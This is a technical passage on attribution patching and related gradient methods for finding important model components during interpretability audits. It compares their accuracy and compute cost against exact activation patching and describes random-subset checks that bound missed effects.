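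Suppose the output score rises by 2 for each unit of weight on the token in the example, and the weights on the other tokens don't affect the score. The original estimate of the head's effect is then −0.04, and the repaired estimate is −1.76.

Keys take more work than queries because one key affects the attention of every later token. Recomputing all the attention weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that when one token's weight changes, the weights on the others all scale by the same factor. The correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

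MLP neurons have a similar flat region, since a neuron well below its threshold barely responds to small changes in its input. Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each neuron's value after its activation function. This choice makes no difference to exact patching, but it removes one source of curvature for attribution patching.

### Cancellation

A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the stream that the final logits are read from, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. These two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. The direct effect is often easy to estimate well, but if the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01. A 10% error in one part has become a 90% error in the total, which could move the component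 far down a ranking of millions.

Kramár and colleagues address this cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each pass sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero, so effects passing through the layer no longer count and can't cancel others. This gives every component one estimate per layer. GradDrop sums the absolute values of each component's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the component's own layer removes its effect entirely.

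Suppose the model in the example has 36 layers, as Pythia-12B does, and the indirect effect runs through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 34 × 0.01) / 35, or 0.038. This is almost four times the original estimate but still well below the true effect of 0.10. In this case GradDrop moves the component up the ranking but doesn't reliably measure its effect.

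GradDrop also requires far more compute than the repair for queries and keys. It needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. For Chinchilla's 80 layers, this adds between 81 and 160 forward-pass equivalents.

### Why small components suit the method

Attribution patching is most accurate when the patch changes activations only slightly. The estimate grows in proportion to the change, while the leading error term grows with its square. Moving an activation ten times as far in the same direction makes the estimate ten times larger and that error term a hundred times larger.

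Nanda compared estimated and exact effects in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The estimates were accurate for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for most whole attention and MLP blocks. They were inaccurate for the full residual stream and the first MLP block. Nanda suggests that this block in effect extends the token embeddings, and that embeddings represent separate words with no smooth path between them.

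Layer normalisation explains much of the error in gradient estimates for the residual stream. The model rescales the stream's vector to a standard length before each block uses it. In a simplified model that only rescales, replacing a clean vector of (1, 0) with a patched vector of (−1, 0) reverses the output. The gradient estimate of this change is zero, because a small step along the vector's own direction alters only its length, and rescaling undoes that.

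Nanda proposes treating the rescaling factor as a constant, which gives the right answer here but the wrong one if the patch halves the vector to (0.5, 0), because the true output then stays the same. Kramár and colleagues analysed this simplified model and found that a constant factor generally helps when the angle between the original and patched vectors is more than 60 degrees, and often hurts when it is smaller. Patching one head or neuron usually turns the stream by much less than that, so they do not treat the factor as constant.

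Large activations also carry several pieces of information, and later layers may combine them. If a later head responds only when two features are both present, a patch that supplies both can have a large effect even though neither has any effect alone. The gradient measures the response to each feature separately, so it misses their combined effect.

Whole layers are few enough to patch exactly. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary activation patching for them and attribution patching for heads and neurons.

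### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching and AtP\*, their version with both repairs, on four models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models released in 2023. They scored neurons separately from attention components, and split each head into its query, key, value and output. They counted every token position as a separate component and used the negative log probability of the correct next token as the output score.

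They used three single prompt pairs. The first asks for a city's country, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. The second uses an indirect-object sentence about a drink in a bar. The third consists of two unrelated fragments from a large collection of text. They also used a set of 120 pairs of indirect-object sentences and a set of 100 pairs that test whether the model chooses "a" or "an".

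For each method, they ranked the components by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted the runs needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than every alternative they tried, including patching components in random order and in groups. It missed a small minority of components. Finding 90% of the most important components took far fewer runs than finding all of them when a few had very low estimated effects.

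The paper uses scatter plots to compare the estimated ranks with the true ones, but gives no correlation. For attention components in Pythia-12B on the city pair, the plot for plain attribution patching has many serious false negatives. A large share of them are queries and keys whose patches greatly change the attention weights, as saturation would predict. The query-key repair removed most of these errors, and GradDrop added little.

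For neurons on the same pair, GradDrop recovered the worst false negatives. To check whether cancellation had caused them, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Two of the three most prominent recovered neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, so indirect effects cancelled most of their direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so something else must explain its low score, such as cancellation between two indirect routes.

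GradDrop helped less on the larger sets of prompts. Cancellation depends on the exact sizes of the opposing effects, which vary from prompt to prompt, so a component hidden on one prompt pair usually shows up on others. The table lists calculated costs for Chinchilla on one 1,024-token pair.

| Method | Forward-pass equivalents | GPU time | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4 | 1.4 seconds | Neurons, over many prompt pairs |
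| With the query-key repair | under 6 | about 2 seconds | Attention components, over many prompt pairs |
| AtP\* | about 87 to 166 | 30 to 60 seconds | A single prompt pair |

On the pair of unrelated fragments, both attribution patching and AtP\* did only somewhat worse than on the matched pairs. This is encouraging for audits, because matched prompts are hard to write for complicated behaviours. But the result comes from a single pair, which the researchers chose because the smallest Pythia model predicted both fragments well.

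Changing the output score made little difference on the indirect-object task. But when Kramár and colleagues changed the direction of patching and measured the true effects by denoising, AtP\* ranked the components noticeably worse on the set of indirect-object sentences, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Newer models and effect sizes

The largest model in the accuracy tests was Pythia-12B, and Kramár and colleagues say they cannot rule out different behaviour in other model families or in the most advanced models. They tested only the ranking of components and did not measure errors in the estimated effect sizes or count false positives, because exact patching of the top-ranked components would correct both.

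Effect sizes matter to an auditor who wants to say that no unpatched component has an effect above some limit. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured them in models of up to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of true effects, depending on the model and task. They also argue that most of the error arises in later parts of the network, which the fixes in AtP\* mostly don't address.

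Attribution patching's accuracy on one model may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and exact effects in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These models differ from chatbots, and the comparison appears to involve whole layers, for which the method is least suited. Still, an auditor who had checked the method only on GR00T N1.7 would not have known that it fails on π0.5. It is safer to patch a sample of components exactly in the model under audit and compare the results with the estimates.

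## Correcting doubtful scores with extra gradient passes

Attribution patching uses only the slope at the clean activation, so it misses any change in slope between the clean and corrupted activations. Several methods use extra gradient passes to get a better estimate. Those that rescore every component at once take little compute compared with exact patching. Correcting one component at a time usually takes more compute than patching that component exactly, so an auditor has few reasons to do it.

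### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients is a technique that researchers first used to find which parts of an input influence a network's output. It replaces the single slope with an average. The researcher moves a component's activation from its corrupted value to its clean value in $m$ equal steps, takes the gradient at each, and multiplies the average gradient by the full difference:

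$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(n) = \delta^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\,n(x^{\text{corr}}) - \frac{k}{m}\delta}, \qquad \delta = n(x^{\text{corr}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})$$

In the sigmoid example, a token's relative score falls from 6 to −2. The attention weight changes by −0.88, but attribution patching estimates −0.02. Averaging the slopes at 6, 4, 2 and 0 and multiplying by the score change of −8 gives −0.75. Using ten evenly spaced points gives −0.83. The estimate approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.

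Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, or three forward-pass equivalents. Ten points for one head therefore take 30, while an exact patch of that head takes one, so the method only makes sense if many components share the passes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten points to score learned features, and the number of passes does not grow with the number of features. But Hanna and colleagues point out that the compute needed to interpolate between component outputs grows with the model's depth. Ten points for each of Chinchilla's 80 layers would take 2,400 forward-pass equivalents, or about 14 minutes of GPU time on a 1,024-token pair.

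Their own method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), blends the prompts instead. It mixes the token embeddings of the clean prompt, $z$, with those of the corrupted prompt, $z'$, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradients at each component's input:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{EAP-IG}}(u \to v) = \big(u(x^{\text{corr}}) - u(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}$$

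This takes $1 + 3m$ forward-pass equivalents, which cover one run on the corrupted prompt and a forward and a backward pass on each of the $m$ mixtures, the last of which is the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues use five mixtures, so their method takes 16 forward-pass equivalents, compared with 4 for attribution patching. The number of multiplications for the edges stays the same because the software can average the gradients first. For Chinchilla's 39.7 million edges, the total is about 7 seconds of GPU time instead of 3.

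EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because that score's gradient is not zero on the mixtures.

Blending the prompts changes every component at once. Zhang and Wang point out that each edge's score therefore includes its interactions with the others, so EAP-IG estimates something different from the effect of patching that edge alone. Adding steps does not remove the difference. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the two inputs with other paths to reduce the effect of saturation.

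### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Other methods keep the single backward pass but change how it handles curved functions. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, short for relevance patching, replace the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient $\rho(n)$:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \delta^{\top} \rho(n)$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The tested version treats linear layers as an ordinary backward pass does, and it treats the rescaling factor in normalisation layers as a constant. When an MLP block multiplies two signals, each signal gets half the credit.

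A common activation function, GELU, multiplies a neuron's input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP treats this factor as a constant too. Suppose the clean input is −0.75, where GELU is almost flat, and the corrupted input is 1. The neuron's output rises by 1.01, but the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of almost zero. RelP multiplies the input change of 1.75 by $\Phi(-0.75)$, which is 0.23, and gets 0.40. That is less than half the true change, but the neuron no longer looks irrelevant. For GELU, RelP's estimate is exact when the patch sets the input to zero.

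RelP needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences, in eight models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The correlation for attention outputs improved less, and in GPT-2 small it fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP had higher correlations than attribution patching for every type of output, but they were only 0.55 to 0.62.

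These tests covered the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, which are few enough to patch exactly. The tests do not show how well RelP ranks millions of neurons. A researcher also has to choose suitable RelP rules for each type of model.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) also changes the backward pass, but it estimates what happens when several interacting components change together. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, developed it after studying how attention compensates for a patch. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering the score of one token moves the attention to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. The gradient for the score $a_j$ of token $j$ is

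$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k \, (g_j - g_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient for that weight. If the two tokens have the same $g$, their terms cancel, and any other token has too little weight to matter. Edin and colleagues found cases like this in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

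GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass by dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, this raises the third token's weight from 0.009 to 0.063, which keeps the gradients of the first two from nearly vanishing. GIM also treats the rescaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals that depend on the same input.

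Halving the gradient corrects a double count, but only for large changes. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a query of $4X$ times a key of $5X$ gives 180 when $X$ is 3. Setting $X$ to 0 lowers the product by 180, while the gradient estimate of the drop is 360, so halving it gives the correct value. But if the patch only lowers $X$ to 2, the true drop is 100, the gradient estimate is 120 and the halved estimate is 60. They call the halving an oversimplification, although removing it made their results worse in most tests.

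GIM estimates joint effects, so it is a poor substitute for patching one component at a time. Zhang and Wang found it significantly less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. GIM may still suggest which components back each other up, which an auditor could then patch together.

The choice of method greatly affects which components rank highly. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored the heads and MLP blocks of five models with EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores was only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. An auditor who gets such different rankings needs exact patches to find out which to trust.

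### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang estimate the error of attribution patching and add it back. They extend the Taylor expansion by one term:

$$I(n) = \hat{I}(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3 \|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation changes. $\Phi$ is the remaining error, and $L_3$ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the path. The corrected estimate is $\hat{I}(n) + \frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$.

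The Hessian is far too large to write out, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. Software can compute this Hessian-vector product by running a second backward pass through the operations of the first.

The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network after the patch. Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of each neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Corrections based on the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

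In the sigmoid example, the second-order term at 6 is −0.08, so the corrected estimate is −0.10. This still misses most of the true change of −0.88. The curve is nearly flat at 6 and its curvature there is also tiny, so neither term contains much information about the steep section further along.

The multi-step version splits the patch into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each:

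$$\hat{I}_K(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n_{k-1}}^{\top} \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(n_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad n_k = n(x^{\text{clean}}) + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

The bound on the remaining error becomes $L_3\|\delta\|^3/(6K^2)$, so doubling the number of steps $K$ divides the bound by four. In the sigmoid example, two steps overshoot, giving −1.09, a larger fall than the attention weight itself. Four steps give −0.95 and eight give −0.89.

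### Accuracy on fourteen model-task pairs

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task, using models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were identifying the indirect object, completing a range of years, and recalling facts. They swapped the names in the first task and replaced one token with a random one in the other two. They scored the output by the log probability of the correct next token. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the full range of true effects.

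| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
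| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The correction worked well on most of the name and year tasks. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked only 27th by estimated effect. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

On the name task with Pythia-410M, using a single step more than doubled the error. The patch changed the activations so much that the second-order term overshot. Using five steps reversed this increase, but the error was only about four points lower than with attribution patching.

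The extra passes barely improved the estimates for factual recall in any model. Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time should converge on the exact effect, yet ten points left errors of 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M. The output score might change too abruptly along the path for ten points to capture, or the estimated and measured effects might differ for a reason unrelated to curvature. Until someone explains these errors, an auditor shouldn't assume that more points will fix a poor estimate.

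The gain also depends on where the researcher measures a component. One step cut the typical error by 56% to 67% for neurons measured before their activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons measured after it. Kramár and colleagues recommend measuring after the activation function, where attribution patching was already accurate to within about 4% to 6%.

### Deciding which scores to distrust

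To avoid correcting everything, Zhang and Wang propose a workflow called Screen-Flag-Fix. The researcher screens all components with attribution patching, flags the doubtful scores, and corrects only those. A reliability score decides which ones to flag:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}(n)|}$$

This compares the second-order term with the estimate. A value near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a value near 1 means curvature could cancel or double it.

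In the sigmoid example, $\tilde{R}$ is about 4, so the workflow correctly flags the head, although one correction step then removes little of the error. The workflow misses the false positive from the previous section, where the token's relative score rises from 0 to 8 and the estimate is four times the true change. The score starts at the sigmoid's midpoint, where there is no curvature, so $\tilde{R}$ is 0 and the workflow does not flag the estimate.

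In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of the flagged estimates were off by half or less. The score performed much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the components with $\tilde{R}$ of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement with a reported 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 saved more compute but lost much of the improvement. In Gemma-2-2B, 19% of components met the 0.3 threshold, and correcting them lowered the typical error by 30%, compared with 90% when every head was corrected.

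Zhang and Wang also prove a limit on the total error that remains after selective correction. The limit applies to the sum of all the effects, so it does not show that any particular component has a small effect. It also depends on $L_3$, which researchers can only estimate by sampling the curvature at a few points. With $L_3$ estimated this way, the limit held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. An auditor who needs a guarantee for every component therefore can't rely on this limit.

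### When a correction is worth its cost

Correcting one head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, which together use about as much compute as five forward passes. An exact patch takes only one forward pass, while the corrected score is still an estimate. With five steps, the correction takes as much compute as about 25 forward passes. At the first step, heads can share the forward pass and the first backward pass, but each still needs its own second backward pass, which takes more compute than a patch.

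Computing the reliability score also requires the Hessian-vector product, as an appendix to Zhang and Wang confirms. Half of $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ is the one-step correction, so a researcher who has computed the score to decide whether to flag a head already has the correction. The 28% figure therefore appears to leave out the compute used for flagging. Flagging can still save compute before a multi-step correction, but patching every head exactly would take less than calculating a separate reliability score for each.

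Zhang and Wang present the correction as the only practical refinement for models of 8 billion parameters or more. They estimate that running integrated gradients separately for each head would take about 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction. But exact patching is a stronger alternative than integrated gradients. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so patching them all on 50 prompts takes 51,200 short forward passes. The study's L40S GPUs read about 0.86 terabytes per second from memory, so even without batching, these passes would take roughly 16 minutes plus software overhead.

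Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) later measured the difference directly in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They applied these methods to the 14,336 neurons in single layers of Gemma-2-9B and corrected the estimates for the 256 neurons with the largest estimated effects. The results for the name task follow, with the total error as a percentage of the total effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
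|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the top-ranked neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

Patching the top-ranked neurons exactly was faster and more accurate than every gradient correction, on this task and the two others. Patching the whole layer exactly took less time than the five-step correction of 256 neurons. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the researchers ran the patches in batches and the products one at a time.

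A correction could still be worthwhile if one Hessian-vector product worked for every component. Zhang and Wang describe a version in which two backward passes per prompt produce corrections for all components together. On Pythia-410M it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. However, the product mixes each head's own curvature with its interactions with all the others.

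Zhang and colleagues measured the interactions between heads in Qwen3-8B. With 32 heads included, the interactions were typically 5.8 times as large as a head's own curvature, and with all 1,152 heads they were 77 times as large. Repeating the calculation with random signs averages out the interactions, but it would take about 6,000 repetitions to reduce the noise to the size of a typical head's own curvature. Exact patching of every head takes only 1,152 forward passes.

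Methods that score all components at once are easier to justify when the number of components is very large. Going from attribution patching to five-step EAP-IG takes 12 more forward-pass equivalents. With the same compute, an auditor could exactly patch only 12 of Chinchilla's 39.7 million edges. The extra passes are worthwhile if the new ranking brings even one important edge near the top. It is uncertain whether it will, because these methods don't estimate the effect of a single patch and often disagree with one another.

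Curvature can also help an auditor choose which heads to patch exactly when the same task covers thousands of prompts. Zhang and colleagues computed 400 Hessian-vector products on 50 prompts and used them to predict which heads would have large errors on later prompts. Assuming an analysis of 10,000 prompts with 128 exact patches each, this lowered the error on factual recall by 31% to 35% compared with using the same total compute to patch the heads with the largest estimates. With only 16 patches per prompt, it raised the error on one model's name task by 39%. For an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was the better use of compute in every setting they tried.

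## Screening with gradients and checking with exact patching

An auditor can score every component with gradients, patch the highest-scoring ones exactly, and then patch random groups of the rest to put a probable upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

### The basic protocol

Kramár and colleagues proposed attribution patching as a filter to apply before activation patching. Their protocol has four steps:

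1. Run attribution patching on every prompt pair and average the absolute estimates for each component.
2. Sort the components by this average.
3. Starting from the top, patch each component exactly and record its true effect.
4. Stop when the budget runs out.

For Chinchilla and one 1,024-token prompt pair, scoring all 2.7 billion neuron-position combinations takes about 1.4 seconds of GPU time, and each exact patch takes 0.36 seconds. In an hour, an auditor could score every combination and patch the top 10,000, or 0.0004% of them. With more prompt pairs, the auditor can patch far fewer components, because each component needs a separate patch on each pair. With 500 pairs, scoring takes about 12 minutes, and the rest of the hour is enough to patch only 16 components.

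Checking a single false positive takes only 0.36 seconds per prompt pair, whereas finding a false negative means working further down the list, which could take years. But large numbers of false positives can also do harm. If 10,000 unimportant components rank above an important one, the auditor will use up the hour before reaching it.

Averaging over prompts can also hide important components. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that had a large effect on only one prompt, for example because they responded to one particular name. Such a component has a small average effect, so it ranks low even if every estimate is correct. An auditor looking for behaviour with a rare trigger would do better to rank components by their largest effect on any single prompt pair.

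### Cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues compare search methods by their cost of verified recall. This is the number of forward passes needed to score the components and then patch down the list until it has included the $K$ components with the largest true effects. For one prompt pair, it can be written as

$$\text{cost}(K) = c_{\text{score}} + \max_{n \in T_K} r(n)$$

where $c_{\text{score}}$ is the compute used for scoring, $T_K$ is the set of $K$ components with the largest true effects, and $r(n)$ is the position of component $n$ in the estimated ranking. A perfect ranking would need only $K$ patches.

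The number of forward passes needed to find a set of components depends entirely on the set's worst-ranked member. Suppose nine of the ten most important components are among the first 30 in the ranking and the tenth is in position 50,000. Finding the nine takes at most 34 passes, including 4 for scoring, but finding all ten takes 50,004.

Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching ranked one head in GPT-2 small 27th, although its true effect was the seventh largest. The method underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. An auditor who patched only the top 20 heads in that ranking would have missed it, and finding the true top seven takes at least 27 patches. The error matters little in GPT-2 small, where patching all 144 heads is easy, but the same error in a list of billions of candidates could take a great deal of compute to correct.

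To compare methods with a single number, Kramár and colleagues average the logarithm of the compute needed to find the top $K$ components over all values of $K$, weighting each by $1/K$ so that large values don't dominate. They then compare the result with that of a perfect ranking. This average can make AtP\* look worse than attribution patching with only the query-key repair, because AtP\* always runs extra backward passes, even when they don't correct any component's ranking. For an auditor who is mainly worried about one badly ranked component, the compute needed to find all of the top components is a more useful measure.

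Computing the cost of verified recall requires the true effect of every component. Kramár and colleagues could measure these effects on short prompts in models of up to 12 billion parameters. An auditor of a larger model can't, and so can't tell from the ranking alone whether the patched components include the ten most important ones.

### Searching without gradients

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching against four methods that use only forward passes.

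The simplest method is brute force, which patches the components in random order. On average, it must patch half of them to find the most important one and ten elevenths to find the top ten. With many prompt pairs, the researcher can do better by patching every component on one pair, fully measuring those with the largest effects so far, and repeating with another pair.

Block search assigns the components to random blocks and patches each block as a whole. It then patches the components in each block one by one, starting with the blocks that had the largest effects. If only one of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron-position combinations has any effect, a search with blocks of about 52,000 needs 52,000 runs to find the right block and up to 52,000 more to find the component, or about 10 hours of GPU time in total. Smaller blocks would mean more blocks to test, while larger ones would leave more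 components to patch individually.

Hierarchical search repeatedly divides the blocks into smaller ones. If only one component matters and each block splits into three, finding it takes three runs at each of about 20 levels, or 60 runs. Kramár and colleagues use this idealised case to justify splitting into three. In a real model, many components have small effects, so the total effect of a large block is a poor guide to whether it contains an important component. Opposite effects within a block can also cancel.

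Random subset search includes each component in a patch with a small probability $p$, independently of the others. After many runs, it estimates a component's effect by comparing the runs that patched it with those that did not:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{SS}}(n) = \bar{i}_n^{+} - \bar{i}_n^{-}$$

Here $\bar{i}_n^{+}$ is the average change in the score when the subset contains $n$, and $\bar{i}_n^{-}$ is the average change when it does not. If these averages are −1.3 and −0.5, the estimated effect is −0.8. Each run provides information about every component, and different runs can use different prompt pairs. Block and hierarchical searches must start again for every pair.

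Attribution patching beat all three group methods, which in turn beat brute force. The group methods remain useful where gradients are least reliable, such as when patching whole layers at each position of a long prompt. For these cases, Kramár and colleagues recommend blocks for a single prompt pair and random subsets for a larger set of pairs.

### A bound on what was missed

The random subsets can also test whether screening missed anything important. After the auditor has set aside the top-ranked components, the check works as follows:

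1. Draw a prompt pair and a random subset of the remaining components.
2. Patch the whole subset in one run and record the change in the score.
3. Repeat this $m$ times, keeping the average and the spread of the results with and without each component.
4. For each component, test the hypothesis that its effect is at least some threshold $\theta$ in size.
5. Find the smallest $\theta$ at which the test rejects this hypothesis for every component.

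The test is Welch's t-test, a standard method for comparing two averages whose spreads may differ. Its statistic is

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_n^{+} - \bar{i}_n^{-}|}{\sqrt{(s_n^{+})^2/k_n^{+} + (s_n^{-})^2/k_n^{-}}}$$

where $s_n^{+}$ and $s_n^{-}$ are the standard deviations of the two groups of runs and $k_n^{+}$ and $k_n^{-}$ are the numbers of runs in them. A large value of $t_n$ means that the measured effect is too far below $\theta$ for chance to be a plausible explanation.

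Each component can be tested at 99% confidence, without the stricter standard normally needed to limit false alarms across billions of tests, because the bound holds only if every component passes. A component with an effect of $\theta$ or more has at most a 1% chance of passing its own test, so a list containing one has at most a 1% chance of passing in full.

The check relies on an additivity assumption: the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. For one prompt pair, if this holds exactly, the standard error of each estimated effect is

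$$\text{SE}_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \neq n} I(j)^2}$$

where the sum covers the other remaining components. The probability $p$ drops out. A larger $p$ means that more runs contain the component, but each of those runs also contains more noise from the others. The formula also shows why screening comes first. The largest effects contribute most of the noise, and the auditor has already removed the ones that attribution patching found.

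Suppose the square root of the sum is 0.1 for Chinchilla's unpatched neurons. After 10,000 runs, which take an hour of GPU time, the standard error is 0.001. Among 2.7 billion components with no effect, the largest estimate would be about 6.3 standard errors by chance, and 99% confidence adds another 2.3. The bound is the total, 8.6 standard errors, or about 0.009. Halving it would take four times as many runs.

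This takes far less compute than the 31 years needed to patch every neuron at each position. But a subset with $p = 0.01$ would contain 27 million of these components, and patching so many at once makes the additivity assumption much less safe.

#### How interactions affect the bound

Kramár and colleagues work out what happens if pairs of components interact. If patching $n$ and $n'$ together changes the score by $\sigma_{nn'}$ more than the sum of their separate effects, the average estimate becomes

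$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{I}_{\text{SS}}(n)\big] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

Some interactions barely bias the estimate. If head A affects the output only through head B, patching B removes A's effect. With $p = 0.01$, only 1% of the runs that patch A also patch B, so the estimate of A's effect is only 1% too small.

Many small interactions can add up to a serious error. Suppose a component has a true effect of −0.5 and interacts with 10,000 others, each adding 0.005. With $p = 0.01$, the bias is +0.5 and the average estimate is zero. The bound could then fall well below the size of the component's true effect. Kramár and colleagues tried probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 for random subset search after finding that larger values consistently did worse. An auditor could repeat the check with a different $p$. The bias in this model is proportional to $p$, so a large bias would shift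 the estimates.

Even a correct bound covers only the effects of patching individual components, averaged over the prompts. If patching two redundant heads together lowers the score by 3 and patching either alone does nothing, the estimate for each at $p = 0.01$ is about −0.03, so neither stands out.

The t-test also assumes, among other things, that the results are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the data and found that this was usually true. They suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the results instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable but would take more compute.

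#### The bound in practice

Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranked highest and computed bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. On a single prompt pair with a large false negative, the check found it fairly early. On a set of many pairs with no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs.

On the set of 120 indirect-object pairs, the check took much less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair, which would take 122,880 runs. The subsets don't have to cover every combination of component and pair, so the check takes relatively less compute as the number of pairs grows. For a single pair, it adds proportionally much more to the total.

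Kramár and colleagues recommend the check when overlooking a component would matter, as it would in most audits. The bound applies to individual components, while other statistical methods can certify claims about whole circuits.

### Correcting the scores that remain

The basic protocol uses each exact patch to replace one estimate. Zhang and colleagues also use it to improve the estimates of components they never patch. Their method, GUIDED-AP, differs from Screen-Flag-Fix, which corrects doubtful estimates with more gradients, because it learns the corrections from exact patches. For a single prompt and one layer of neurons, it uses 256 patches:

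1. Score every neuron with attribution patching, sort the neurons by absolute score, and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight randomly chosen neurons from each group and calculate the error of each estimate, meaning the exact effect minus the estimated one.
3. Take the median of these 64 errors and add it to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.
4. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest absolute scores.

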